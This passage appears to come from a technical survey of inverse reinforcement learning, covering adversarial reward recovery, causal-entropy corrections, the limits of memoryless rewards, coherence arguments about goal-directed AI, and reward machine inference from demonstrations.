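A good test of a recovered reward is to freeze it and train a new agent on it from scratch. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) found that modern adversarial methods consistently failed this test, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. Older algorithms trained an agent to completion for every reward they considered, so each reward had to work for an untrained agent. Newer algorithms improve the agent only slightly for each reward, so the final reward can be good enough to correct a nearly trained agent but useless for training a new one.

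*EvIL* addresses this by averaging several reward models, using a more stable loss, and occasionally resetting the policy at random. After a reset, the sampler again produces mistakes typical of early training, so the reward has to account for them. Sapora and colleagues also learned a shaping term that speeds up retraining, because two rewards with the same best behaviour can differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from.

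Some results from 2026 are more encouraging. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) compared several methods on ship routes in the Arctic. New agents trained on the frozen reward from one form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning reached held-out destinations in 59% of episodes, compared with 9% for random actions. Rewards that depended only on the state transferred best, at 81%. New agents also succeeded in 59% of episodes using the reward from a method that infers hidden context as well, although the policy trained alongside that reward succeeded in only 4%. This is the reverse of the almond-pouring result, so a policy's success or failure is a poor guide to the quality of the reward learned with it.

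The same study made a reward from GAIL's discriminator, and new agents trained with it reached the goal 62% of the time. In theory, the discriminator should become useless at convergence, but training rarely converges exactly, so it probably still contained some information. The amount depends on when training stops, which may be why results varied far more between runs than with the adversarial method (a spread of 10.6 points against 1.1).

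Other recent methods avoid training a sampler against a discriminator. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) recovers the reward at the end of a fixed series of steps. In most of the maze and kitchen tasks, new agents trained on its rewards matched or nearly matched those using the best alternative. On two higher-dimensional tasks, the only test was whether the reward distinguished good trajectories from bad ones.

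*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) fits the demonstrator's policy with a classifier, then computes the reward by regression. It needs no sampler, so coverage depends on the demonstrations, and its error bound grows when they include too few of the relevant states. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect of poor coverage in a simulated recommendation service. For two existing methods, performance fell by about 17 percentage points for each additional 10% of time that the new agent spent outside the situations in the demonstrations. A method that pools many tasks and assumes their rewards share a few components showed no measurable decline.

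### Random environments and the problem of luck

In a random environment, the whole-trajectory formula overstates the chance of low-cost outcomes, and no sampler can fix this. In the earlier choice between a sure cost of 2 and an even gamble on 0 or 4, the formula's demonstrator gambles 79% of the time and wins 98% of those gambles. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that the formula in effect describes an agent that can change the probabilities of random events, with a penalty that depends on how far it moves them from their true values.

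Working backwards through the formula (without discounting) gives the value of an action as

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')}\big].$$

One very good outcome can dominate this average, however bad the others are. In the example, the gamble counts as a cost of 0.68 instead of 2. Even if losing cost a million, the model's demonstrator would still gamble 79% of the time.

This also distorts what an observer infers. Suppose the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model and gambles half the time, winning and losing equally often. An observer who fits the whole-trajectory formula to the resulting frequencies (50% sure option, 25% wins, 25% losses) infers that all three outcomes have the same cost, which implies that the demonstrator doesn't mind losing.

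Importance sampling does not remove the problem. The transition probabilities appear both in the formula and in $q$, so they cancel in the weights and the observer does not need to know them. But lucky samples keep their large weights. If the sampler gambles half the time, wins make up a quarter of its trajectories but 78% of the total weight. The sampler can't become the ideal one either, because it would have to win 98% of its gambles.

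The repair is to let the demonstrator choose only her policy and to keep the environment's probabilities as they are. Levine derives it by looking for the trajectory distribution closest to the exponential formula among those of the form

$$\hat p(\xi) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

The transition probabilities cancel in the divergence between this distribution and the formula. This leaves the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy to be maximised, which is the maximum causal entropy objective. The value of an action is then $r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$, so each outcome is weighted by its actual probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore treats the optimism of the uncorrected version as an artefact of the calculation.

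With the causal model, an observer who sees the demonstrator gamble half the time correctly concludes that the average cost of winning and losing equals the sure cost, but she can't tell how much worse losing is than winning. To find out, she has to see the demonstrator face different odds. If the chance of winning rises to 75%, a demonstrator with costs of 0 and 4 will gamble 73% of the time, while one who is indifferent between winning and losing will still gamble half the time.

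## Costs that depend on history, and why they can explain any behaviour

Most of the recovery results so far concern memoryless costs. Some objectives depend on history, and the best memoryless cost can then predict the opposite of what the demonstrator does. Letting the cost depend on the whole history removes that error. But for every behaviour there is a history-dependent cost that fits it, so we could never find that the demonstrator has no objective.

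### Choices that only make sense together

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey to an agent through a memoryless reward. They considered three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they found a task that no memoryless reward can express.

Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, $a$ and $b$. The agent should take a different action in each state, in either order, like a diner who wants fish at one meal and meat at the other. A memoryless reward cannot express this objective, for the same reason as in the two-letter example. The two acceptable trajectories must have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable ones cannot both be better. Changing the discount factor does not help.

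Tasks that no memoryless reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used linear programming to check whether any memoryless reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

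Using several memoryless rewards helps partly. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that they can single out any set of deterministic policies. For the diner, one reward could count fish meals and another meat meals, with a minimum of one each. But a diner who tosses a coin before each meal also averages one of each, even though half the time she eats the same thing twice.

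### The best memoryless fit to the two letters

The two-letter demonstrator has a similar objective, in which the costs of AA and BB add up to 5 and those of AB and BA add up to 2. Suppose an observer with unlimited data still fits a separate cost for each letter at each time step. The best fit matches how often each letter appears at each step. The demonstrator picks A first 86.0% of the time and B second 79.5%, and the fitted model treats these as independent events. The table shows the result, with the costs shifted so that AB costs 0.

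| Picks | True cost | True probability | Fitted cost | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0 | 0.757 | 0 | 0.684 |
| AA | 2 | 0.102 | 1.36 | 0.176 |
| BA | 2 | 0.102 | 3.17 | 0.029 |
| BB | 3 | 0.038 | 1.81 | 0.111 |

After a first B, the real demonstrator picks A 73% of the time, but the fitted model picks B 80% of the time. This is because the second letter is usually B and the model's choice cannot depend on the first letter.

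An observer could easily miss this because AB has the lowest cost in both columns, so an agent that minimises the fitted cost behaves perfectly unless it slips. If it starts with B by mistake, it goes on to complete BB, the pair the demonstrator most wants to avoid.

### Fair shares, caution and keeping options open

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes three broader kinds of objective that cause problems for memoryless rewards. The first combines several aims. Suppose a woman gives treats to two dogs and ranks her policies by the expected total of whichever dog gets less. Skalse and Abate prove that a memoryless reward can express a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. A weighted sum gives each dog's treats a fixed value. If one dog's treats are worth more, the best policy gives that dog everything, and if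 they are worth the same, giving one dog everything is as good as sharing. Neither result fits the woman's ranking, which puts sharing above giving one dog everything.

Caution about risk is another objective that a memoryless reward generally cannot express. Economists usually model it with a concave function of the total reward, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that if two memoryless rewards with the same discount factor of at least 0.5 rank all conceivable trajectories alike, then one total is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. No memoryless reward therefore has a total equal to, for example, the logarithm of another reward's total. The theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, including those that a particular environment may rule out, and exceptions exist in environments whose paths branch and never rejoin.

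*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows why avoiding risk can require memory. An agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses 0 or 1. Suppose it wants a high average total but dislikes variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. If the agent's objective subtracts more than 2 for each unit of variance, the second plan is better, and the agent cannot follow it without remembering the first number.

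Skalse and Abate call their last kind of task modal, because it concerns what is possible. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point. A hiker following it may refuse to go down any slope she could not climb back up, even if she does not plan to turn back. In one known landscape, a memoryless reward can express this by penalising each place with no way back. If somebody then fixes a rope to one of the slopes so that she can climb it, the reward wrongly penalises the place below. Skalse and Abate prove that no memoryless reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task does not actually depend on what is possible.

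A cost that depends on history solves only some of these problems. If the woman cares about how many treats each dog has actually had by the end of the day, the cost can be based on those counts. But if she ranks policies by expected totals, as in Skalse and Abate's definition, no cost on trajectories reproduces her ranking. Tossing a coin between "everything to the first dog" and "everything to the second" has an expected cost halfway between the two, but she prefers the coin toss to both. Recording more of the hiker's history does not help either, because the record of her walk is the same whether or not there was a rope.

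### When a memoryless reward exists

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what a set of preferences must satisfy for a memoryless reward to represent it. They begin with preferences between histories, including gambles over histories. If these satisfy the four standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern (which among other things rule out preferences that go round in circles), some utility function $u$ on histories represents them. A fifth axiom is necessary and sufficient for a memoryless reward. It is equivalent to

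$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history in which the step $t$ happens first and $h$ follows, and $\gamma(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two continuations, or wipe it out, but must not reverse it.

The two-letter demonstrator violates this. Continuing with B is 2 units better than continuing with A after a first A, but 1 unit worse after a first B. Both differences would have to be non-negative multiples of $u(\text{B}) - u(\text{A})$, which is impossible because their signs differ.

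Without the fifth axiom, the utility can still be divided into a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step $t$ after a history $h$ as $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, the change in utility from that step. These rewards add up to the total utility, but each may depend on everything that came before.

### Any policy is optimal for some cost over histories

Once the cost may depend on history, it can make any behaviour optimal. Let $\pi$ be a deterministic policy that chooses an action $\pi(h)$ after each history $h$, for any reason or none. Define the cost

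$$c(h,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a = \pi(h),\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ has a total cost of zero. No total can be negative, and an agent that departs from $\pi$ with positive probability has a positive expected cost. So $\pi$ is optimal, and every other optimal policy behaves in the same way. If $\pi$ is random, assigning a cost of 1 to the actions it never takes still makes it optimal, but other policies that avoid those actions are then also optimal.

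For a demonstrator who follows the maximum causal entropy model, a different cost reproduces the exact probabilities:

$$c(h,a) = -\alpha \log \pi(a \mid h).$$

This is the formula of Cao and colleagues, written as a cost, with the history in place of the state and $v = 0$. The value is zero at the end of the task and, by backward induction, equals $\alpha \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) = 0$ after every history, so the demonstrator takes each action with probability $\pi(a \mid h)$. An action that the demonstrator never takes has infinite cost.

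Neither proof uses any fact about the demonstrator. They apply to a chess champion, to someone talking in her sleep and to a coin. With a memoryless cost, by contrast, the data can at least prove the observer wrong. If each letter has its own cost at each step and the noise is of the maximum-entropy kind, then

$$P(\text{AB})\,P(\text{BA}) = P(\text{AA})\,P(\text{BB}).$$

In the two-letter record, the left side is 20 times the right side, so no such cost can be correct. An unrestricted cost over histories doesn't imply any such equation, so no record could contradict it.

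### Does maximising something mean having a goal?

The same construction appears in a debate about advanced AI. According to coherence arguments, an agent whose choices do not maximise the expected value of some utility function will needlessly lose things it wants. For example, someone who will pay a penny each time to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice and juice for tea can keep trading until her money runs out. Some people concluded that a very capable AI would avoid such losses, and would therefore pursue goals in the way that makes a slightly wrong goal dangerous.

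The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion does not follow. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out his reasoning. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so knowing that a system maximises some utility function does not show that it has a goal. Even the woman who swaps drinks in circles is behaving optimally if her cost over histories is one pound for every swap she turns down.

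According to the comment, the argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah. She thinks that coherence arguments give a reason to expect goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

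For someone inferring a cost from behaviour, the most useful reply to Shah is that the construction works only because the cost is unrestricted. If we assume the cost depends only on the demonstrator's final number of Bs, AB and BA must be equally likely in a deterministic environment, so a record in which AB is seven times as common as BA refutes that assumption.

A limit on complexity has a similar effect. Suppose the demonstrator makes ten picks instead of two. She may have to pick after any of 1,023 histories, so there are $2^{1023}$ deterministic policies. Fewer than $2^{101}$ costs can be described in 100 bits or less. If a fixed rule breaks ties, each cost selects one policy, so these short costs select fewer than one in $2^{922}$ of the policies. If one of them fit a complete policy, that would be strong evidence that the fit was not a coincidence.

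But an observer rarely sees a complete policy. A deterministic demonstrator in this environment produces the same ten letters every time, and a cost that lists those ten letters is also short. The complexity penalty is effective only when the record is much longer than the description of the cost. Thousands of games by a strong chess player easily meet this condition. "Losing is bad" is a very short objective, and together with a good search program it predicts many of her moves. A cost that penalizes her for departing from what she did must list all the moves, and it does not predict her moves in the next game.

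Simplicity alone does not separate goals from habits either. If a man taps the table once a second, a cost of 1 for each missed tap is short to describe and will predict his behaviour tomorrow well. In general, a cost that penalises departures from a policy is hardly longer than a description of the policy, so a simple habit always has a simple cost. To find out whether the man is trying to achieve anything, an observer can limit what the cost may depend on, for example to events beyond his fingers, or tie his hand down and see whether he looks for another way to make the noise.

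### What the probabilities of trajectories determine

None of this makes inference from behaviour hopeless, provided that the observer is entitled to assume that the demonstrator has an objective and follows the maximum-entropy model. In a deterministic environment with noise level $\alpha$, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to $e^{-C(\xi)/\alpha}$. For two trajectories with the same starting point, taking logarithms therefore gives

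$$C(\xi) - C(\xi') = \alpha \log \frac{P(\xi')}{P(\xi)}.$$

If the observer knows $\alpha$, perfect data determine every difference in cost between whole trajectories, no matter how the cost depends on history. In the two-letter example with $\alpha = 1$, AB is 7.39 times as likely as AA, so AA costs $\log 7.39 = 2$ more. The universal construction gives the same difference. Summing $-\log \pi(a \mid h)$ over the two picks gives 0.28 for AB, 2.28 for AA and BA, and 3.28 for BB, which are the true costs plus $\log Z$. So although this construction can explain any behaviour, its cost is correct up to a constant when the demonstrator follows the model.

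The way the total divides among the steps remains free. Let $F$ be any function of the history so far that is zero once the task is over, and write $ha$ for the history $h$ followed by action $a$. Replace the cost of each step by

$$c'(h,a) = c(h,a) + F(h) - F(ha).$$

This is potential shaping with a history in place of a state, so it changes all the totals by the same amount. The table gives three divisions that lead to the same behaviour.

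| Pick | Charged at the end | Charged early | From log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| B first | 0 | 2 | 1.96 |
| A after A | 2 | 2 | 2.13 |
| B after A | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| A after B | 2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| B after B | 3 | 1 | 1.31 |

The division starts to matter if something can interrupt the task. In the first column, a demonstrator who has to stop after one pick does not care which letter she picked. In the second, her cost is 2 higher if she stops after B than if she stops after A. We could tell which column is right by watching her do a version of the task that she knows will end after one pick, if she feels the same about an unfinished pair as about a single letter.

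In a random environment, as the choice between a sure cost and a gamble showed, even the totals are less certain.

### If the noise level is unknown

As with memoryless rewards, the record then determines only $C/\alpha$. Costs of 0, 2, 2 and 3 with $\alpha = 1$ produce the same behaviour as costs of 0, 20, 20 and 30 with $\alpha = 10$, because the second demonstrator cares more about the differences but chooses less carefully. The observer can still rank the trajectories by cost, and can tell that going from AB to BB is 1.5 times as bad as going from AB to AA. She cannot say how much money the demonstrator would give up to avoid BB unless she knows from another source what at least one of the cost differences is worth in money.

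Many methods set the noise level by hand. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) use Boltzmann choice and fix the reliability parameter $\beta$ at 50 in all their experiments. They warn that if $\beta$ is too low, some rewards that fit the data less well will look more plausible than the true one. If it is too high, similar rewards have enormously different likelihoods, and the search gets stuck.

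The problem is worse if the noise level also depends on history. Suppose a first B flusters the demonstrator, so that her entropy weight for the next pick is 10 instead of 1. To produce the same record, BA must then cost 4.8 more than AB, and BB 14.8 more, while AA still costs only 2 more. AA and BA are equally common in the record, so an observer who assumes constant noise would wrongly conclude that the demonstrator dislikes them equally.

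### Putting the memory into the state

The patient's calendar recorded the past in the state, which made the cost of a daily tablet memoryless. More generally, let $m$ be a summary of the past that a fixed rule updates after each step. The new state is the pair $(s,m)$. If $m$ keeps enough information, the methods and theorems for memoryless costs apply again. Bowling and colleagues mention that later work by Abel and others resolves the two-state counterexample this way, and note that a larger state also repairs their example of the agent that dislikes variance.

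For the two letters, the only history needed is the first pick. This gives three situations: the start, after A, and after B. Each has two possible picks, so the cost has six numbers, as in the table above. The record gives three independent probabilities, which leaves three of the six numbers free, one for each situation. This matches the earlier count for memoryless rewards.

A list of states and the actions taken in them is no longer enough data, because the right action in a state may depend on earlier events. Topper and colleagues therefore record, with each action, the whole sequence of relevant events that the demonstrator had seen before taking it. An observer can then compute the memory $m$ for any summary of those events she wants to try.

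Using the entire history as the summary leaves nothing out, but the number of situations doubles with each further pick between two letters. Suppose the observer has 1,000 demonstrations of 20 picks each, or 20,000 picks in total.

| What the state remembers | Situations | Average picks per situation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 20,000 |
| The last letter | 3 | 6,667 |
| The last five letters | 63 | 317 |
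| The last ten letters | 2,047 | 10 |
| Everything | 1,048,575 | 0.02 |

If the demonstrator chooses B 27% of the time in one situation, the observer can use 500 picks to estimate the difference in value between the two letters to within about 0.1 (one standard error, with $\alpha = 1$). From a single pick, her best estimate is that the letter not chosen is infinitely costly. When the state is the full history, almost every situation late in the task occurs once or never, so her estimates only record what the demonstrator happened to do. The number of possible histories grows with their length, and Abel and colleagues give this as one reason to doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning.

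If the summary keeps too little of the history, the model again fails to fit the demonstrations, following a first B with another B. The observer needs a summary that keeps the first letter if it matters and drops nearly everything else. She usually has to work out which parts of the past matter from the same demonstrations she uses to infer the cost.

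## Recovering the demonstrator's memory with reward machines

A reward machine summarizes the past using a few nodes. Each event moves the machine to another node or leaves it where it is, and the reward depends on the current node and the event. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 so that designers could write down tasks with several stages. An observer must instead work out the nodes by watching someone carry out the task.

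### A patrol through four rooms

A reward machine consists of a finite set of nodes $U$, a starting node $u_0$, a set of events, a transition function $\delta_u$ and a reward function $\delta_r$. If event $e$ happens at node $u$, the machine moves to node $\delta_u(u,e)$ and outputs the reward $\delta_r(u,e)$. A labelling function $L$ gives the event $L(s)$ that occurs when the agent enters state $s$.

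*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses a patrol as its main example. An agent moves around a grid of 16 cells, occasionally slipping into a neighbouring cell. Each cell belongs to room A, B, C or D, and the event is the room's name. The agent must visit the rooms in the order A, B, C, D, over and over. The reward machine has four nodes.

| Node | Event A | Event B | Event C | Event D |
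|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | Go to $u_1$ | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| $u_1$ | Stay | Go to $u_2$ | Stay | Stay |
| $u_2$ | Stay | Stay | Go to $u_3$ | Stay |
| $u_3$ | Stay | Stay | Stay | Go to $u_0$, reward 1 |

An agent that spends three steps in A and then enters B and then C produces the events AAABC, which take the machine to $u_3$. Entering D gives a reward of 1 if the machine is at $u_3$ and 0 otherwise, so the reward depends on history.

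The node is a summary of the past of the kind described earlier, so the reward is memoryless on pairs $(s,u)$ of a cell and a node. Researchers call the environment with these larger states the product. Its transition probabilities are

$$P'(s',u' \mid s,u,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u,L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The patrol has $16 \times 4 = 64$ pairs. At most 48 of them can occur, because in the other 16 the agent would already be in the room it still has to enter.

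### Same place, different behaviour

The demonstrator knows which node it is at, but the observer sees only the cells and the events. Let $\sigma$ be the sequence of events so far, and let $\delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)$ be the node that the machine reaches after all of them. The policy that the observer can see is then

$$\pi(a \mid s,\sigma) = \pi_{\text{prod}}\big(a \mid s,\,\delta_u^*(u_0,\sigma)\big).$$

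Shehab and colleagues call this the prefix tree policy. The history affects the action only through the node, so if the demonstrator acts differently in the same state after two histories, those histories must lead to different nodes.

Suppose the agent is in a cell of room B. It heads for C if it came from A, but for A if it started in B. The histories AB and B therefore lead to different nodes of the reward machine, and the observer knows this without seeing any rewards.

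Identical behaviour doesn't show that two histories lead to the same node, because two nodes can have the same policy.

The two-letter demonstrator picks A 86% of the time at the start, 12% after an A, and 73% after a B. These probabilities are all different, so any machine for this demonstrator needs at least three nodes.

### Finding the smallest machine

The algorithm of Shehab and colleagues first collects every pair of histories, up to some length, that end in the same state but after which the demonstrator acts differently. It then looks for a reward machine that sends the two histories in each pair to different nodes. Finding such a machine is a Boolean satisfiability problem, in which yes-or-no variables must satisfy a set of logical conditions, and good general-purpose solvers exist for these problems.

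The variable $b_{iej}$ is 1 if event $e$ takes the machine from node $i$ to node $j$. Every combination of node and event must have exactly one destination. With four nodes and four events there are 64 variables and $4^{16}$ possible machines, or about 4.3 billion. For each event, let $B_e$ be the matrix with entries $b_{iej}$. The product

$$(1,0,\dots,0)\,B_{e_1}B_{e_2}\cdots B_{e_l}$$

has a 1 in the position of the node that the machine reaches after the events $e_1,\dots,e_l$, and 0 elsewhere. For each pair of histories, the solver must choose the variables so that the two products have their 1 in different positions.

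If the time spent on a stage does not matter, the user can add the condition that any event taking the machine to a node must leave it there if it happens again. AAABC and ABC are then equivalent, so the algorithm can keep only the shortest version of each pair.

The algorithm tries machines with one node, then two, and so on until the solver finds a solution. Without this preference for small machines, the solver could give every history its own node, which would be no better than an unrestricted history-dependent cost.

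The last step is to find the rewards. Shehab and colleagues assume that the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model, so the formula of Cao and colleagues holds for every pair $(s,u)$ and action $a$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\delta_r(u,L(s'))\big] = \alpha\log\pi(a \mid s,u) + v(s,u) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[v(s',u')\big].$$

If all 48 pairs occur in the patrol, this gives 192 linear equations in 64 unknowns (48 values and 16 rewards). Most policies would not satisfy all of these equations, so the observer can find out that her model is wrong. Shehab and colleagues note that their procedure also works if the reward can depend on the cell and the action as well as the node. The observer then loses this check on her model, because every policy fits some reward of this kind.

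### How long the histories must be

The algorithm can only compare histories up to some finite length $l$. A machine that fits all of these could still be wrong about longer ones. Shehab and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if

$$l \ge |S|\,u_{\max}^2,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states in the environment and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of nodes that the observer knows in advance. The algorithm then returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning that a demonstrator who follows either machine acts in the same way in every state after every possible history.

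The proof runs the true machine and the learned machine side by side. There are at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$ combinations of the agent's state and the two machines' nodes. Suppose the learned machine wrongly sends two long histories to the same node, even though the demonstrator acts differently after them in some state $s$.

If one of these histories is longer than the number of joint situations, some joint situation must occur in it twice. Cutting out the part between the two occurrences leaves a shorter history that is still possible and ends in the same joint situation. Repeating this shortens both histories to a length of at most $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$. The true machine still reaches the same nodes, so the demonstrator still acts differently in $s$ after the two shortened histories. The learned machine still sends both to the same node. But the algorithm has already compared all histories up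 to this length and would have rejected such a machine.

For the patrol, the bound is $16 \times 4^2 = 256$ steps. There are $4^{256}$, or about $10^{154}$, sequences of 256 room names, which is too many to check even though the layout of the rooms rules many of them out. The theorem shows that a finite record of the policy is enough in principle, and much shorter histories were enough in the experiments.

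| Task | States | Bound on length | Length used | Pairs of histories | Solver time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 |
| Patrol, repeated events kept | 16 | 256 | 6 | 168,341 | 6.97 |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 |
| Stacking blocks in order | 60 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 |
| Stacking with a forbidden arrangement | 60 | 540 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.48 |

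With histories of length 6, six machines fitted the patrol. They differed only in the names of the three nodes other than the start, so the algorithm had recovered the true machine as well as possible. The hallway made longer histories necessary because the agent has to cross it between rooms, so the shortest way to reach $u_3$ is AHBHC instead of ABC.

### Paid by the round or by the room

Even with the right nodes, the observer cannot distinguish between rewards that differ by potential shaping. Adding $\Phi(u) - \gamma\Phi(u')$ to the reward for moving from $u$ to $u'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the node, gives a reward that still depends only on the node and the event, so the 192 equations cannot rule it out. In the patrol, this leaves at least four of the 64 unknowns free, one for each node.

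Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, the value that Shehab and colleagues used, and let $\Phi$ be 0, −0.25, −0.5 and −0.75 at the four nodes in order. The reward of 1 for completing a round then becomes a reward of between 0.24 and 0.25 for entering each room in turn, with a penalty of less than 0.01 for every step spent at $u_1$, $u_2$ or $u_3$ without moving on. A guard who cares only about finished rounds patrols identically to one who gets some satisfaction from every room she checks, so the observer cannot tell from the record which of the two is patrolling.

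### When success and failure look alike

In the block tasks, the agent has three coloured blocks and three piles, and each move takes the top block from one pile and puts it on another. One task is to build three arrangements in a fixed order. With a limit of three nodes, Shehab and colleagues found two machines, which differ only in their node names.

In the other task, the agent should build a first arrangement and then a second without passing through a forbidden one. The true machine has four nodes: the start, the node after the first arrangement, success and failure. If the agent succeeds, the machine moves to the success node and gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. If the agent passes through the forbidden arrangement, it immediately receives 0.2, and the machine moves to the failure node and gives no reward from then on.

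The algorithm found a machine with only three nodes, in which success and failure share a node. The agent always gets its reward after success and gets nothing after failure, whatever it does next. It moves blocks at random in both cases, so no pair of histories shows that success and failure need separate nodes. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four nodes, more than 1,000 machines fitted the same policy.

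Longer histories cannot single out a four-node machine, although the paper suggests that they would be needed to do so. The agent acts at random forever after either outcome, so a machine could move from the success node to the failure node at some later event and still fit histories of any length.

The three-node machine still preserves some of the demonstrator's preference, because it can give a larger reward for entering the shared node after success than after failure. A reward of 1 per step forever is worth 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so a single reward of about 100 for completing the task leads to the same behaviour. However, we can no longer tell from the machine whether the demonstrator values having the finished tower or only finishing it.

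That matters as soon as the situation changes. Suppose the demonstrator gets a button that knocks everything down and restarts the task. A demonstrator who has failed will press it. After a success, one who values the standing tower will leave the button alone, but one who gets a single reward for finishing will press it to get another. A robot that had learned the three-node machine would do the same, repeatedly knocking down towers it had built. The observer could prevent this by watching what the demonstrator does with the button before she fits the machine.

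### Learning what counts as an event

So far the observer has known which cells belong to which room. In real tasks, the observer often doesn't know which features the demonstrator responds to. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) therefore lets the solver choose the labels as well. Extra yes-or-no variables record which event each cell produces, and the pairs now consist of sequences of cells instead of events. The bound on the length, $|S|\,u_{\max}^2$, still holds, with almost the same proof.

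With histories of length 9, the method recovered both the patrol machine and the rooms. The solver found 36 solutions, which differ only in how they name the nodes (six ways) and the rooms (six ways). The method also recovered irregular rooms shaped like Tetris pieces. In a warehouse task, the agent carried goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous cells. The method gave the pickup point, the drop-off point and the dangerous cells one label each, and put all the other cells under a fourth because the differences among those other cells had no effect on the task.

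There are many more sequences of cells than sequences of rooms. At length 9, the patrol had 382,000 possible trajectories and 414 million pairs. The pairs took up about 25 gigabytes, so Shehab and colleagues had to give the solver a random sample of them.

Their alternative is to start with short histories, find the machines that fit, and then choose which longer histories to ask about. The best pair of histories is one that half of the remaining machines send to the same node and half send to different nodes. If the demonstrator acts differently after the two histories, the machines that send them to the same node are ruled out. If it acts the same way, no machine is ruled out, because different nodes can have the same policy. A question therefore halves the number of remaining machines at best, and often leaves it unchanged.

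Even so, the method worked well. In the patrol, it started with histories of length 6 and 1,152 candidates, and could ask about 250 pairs for each added step. When it used 200 candidates to choose its questions, it had narrowed the field to the correct set of machines by length 13 in 29 of 30 trials. Random questions left an average of 378 candidates. With chosen questions, the pairs needed 0.15 gigabytes and the run took about an hour instead of two. In the warehouse, chosen questions always succeeded by length 12 when the method used 100 candidates to pick them, while random questions had achieved nothing by length 20.

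These figures assume that the observer can find out exactly how the demonstrator would act after any history she names. This is easy with a simulated agent, but a person would have to act out each history many times.

*Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) learned both the labels and the machine from video demonstrations, so Shehab and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they describe their 2026 method as the first to learn both from states alone. The 2024 method groups similar video frames and treats the most frequent groups as subgoals, since demonstrators visit subgoals more often than other states. This rule is sensible for a robot that stacks and sorts objects, but it would do worse in a building where every route passes through the same doorway, because the doorway would appear in every demonstration even though nobody is trying to reach it.

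### Memory that is not part of the objective

The search for nodes does not assume that the demonstrator is pursuing anything. Shehab and colleagues point out that it works for any policy that depends on history through a finite machine, whether or not the policy is optimal. A pianist who plays a piece from memory has such a policy, because her next note depends on how far she has got. Finding the nodes shows what she keeps track of, but only the last step, in which the observer looks for rewards, bears on whether she is trying to achieve anything.

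People also use memory to make up for what they cannot see. Shehab and colleagues distinguish this from using memory to track progress in a task, which is what their method is meant to recover. In the earlier *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Icarte, 2019), an agent learned a reward machine from its own experience and used the machine's nodes to remember things about its surroundings that it could not currently see.

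Behaviour alone may not show whether a demonstrator's reward depends on history or she has learned something about the environment. Suppose a guard tries the door between B and C, finds it locked and from then on takes the long way round. She now acts differently in the same cell than she did before, so the algorithm puts the two histories at different nodes. An observer whose model of the environment leaves out the lock will then look for a reward that makes the guard dislike the short route after touching the door. If someone unlocks the door and tells her, she will go back to the short route, but an agent with the recovered reward will not.

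### From exact policies to real recordings

The depth theorem requires the observer to know the policy exactly. If she has only recordings, she must estimate the probability of each action from how often the demonstrator took it in a given state after a given history. The estimates for two histories almost always differ slightly, even when both histories lead to the same node. If she treated every such difference as real, she would assign nearly every history its own node.

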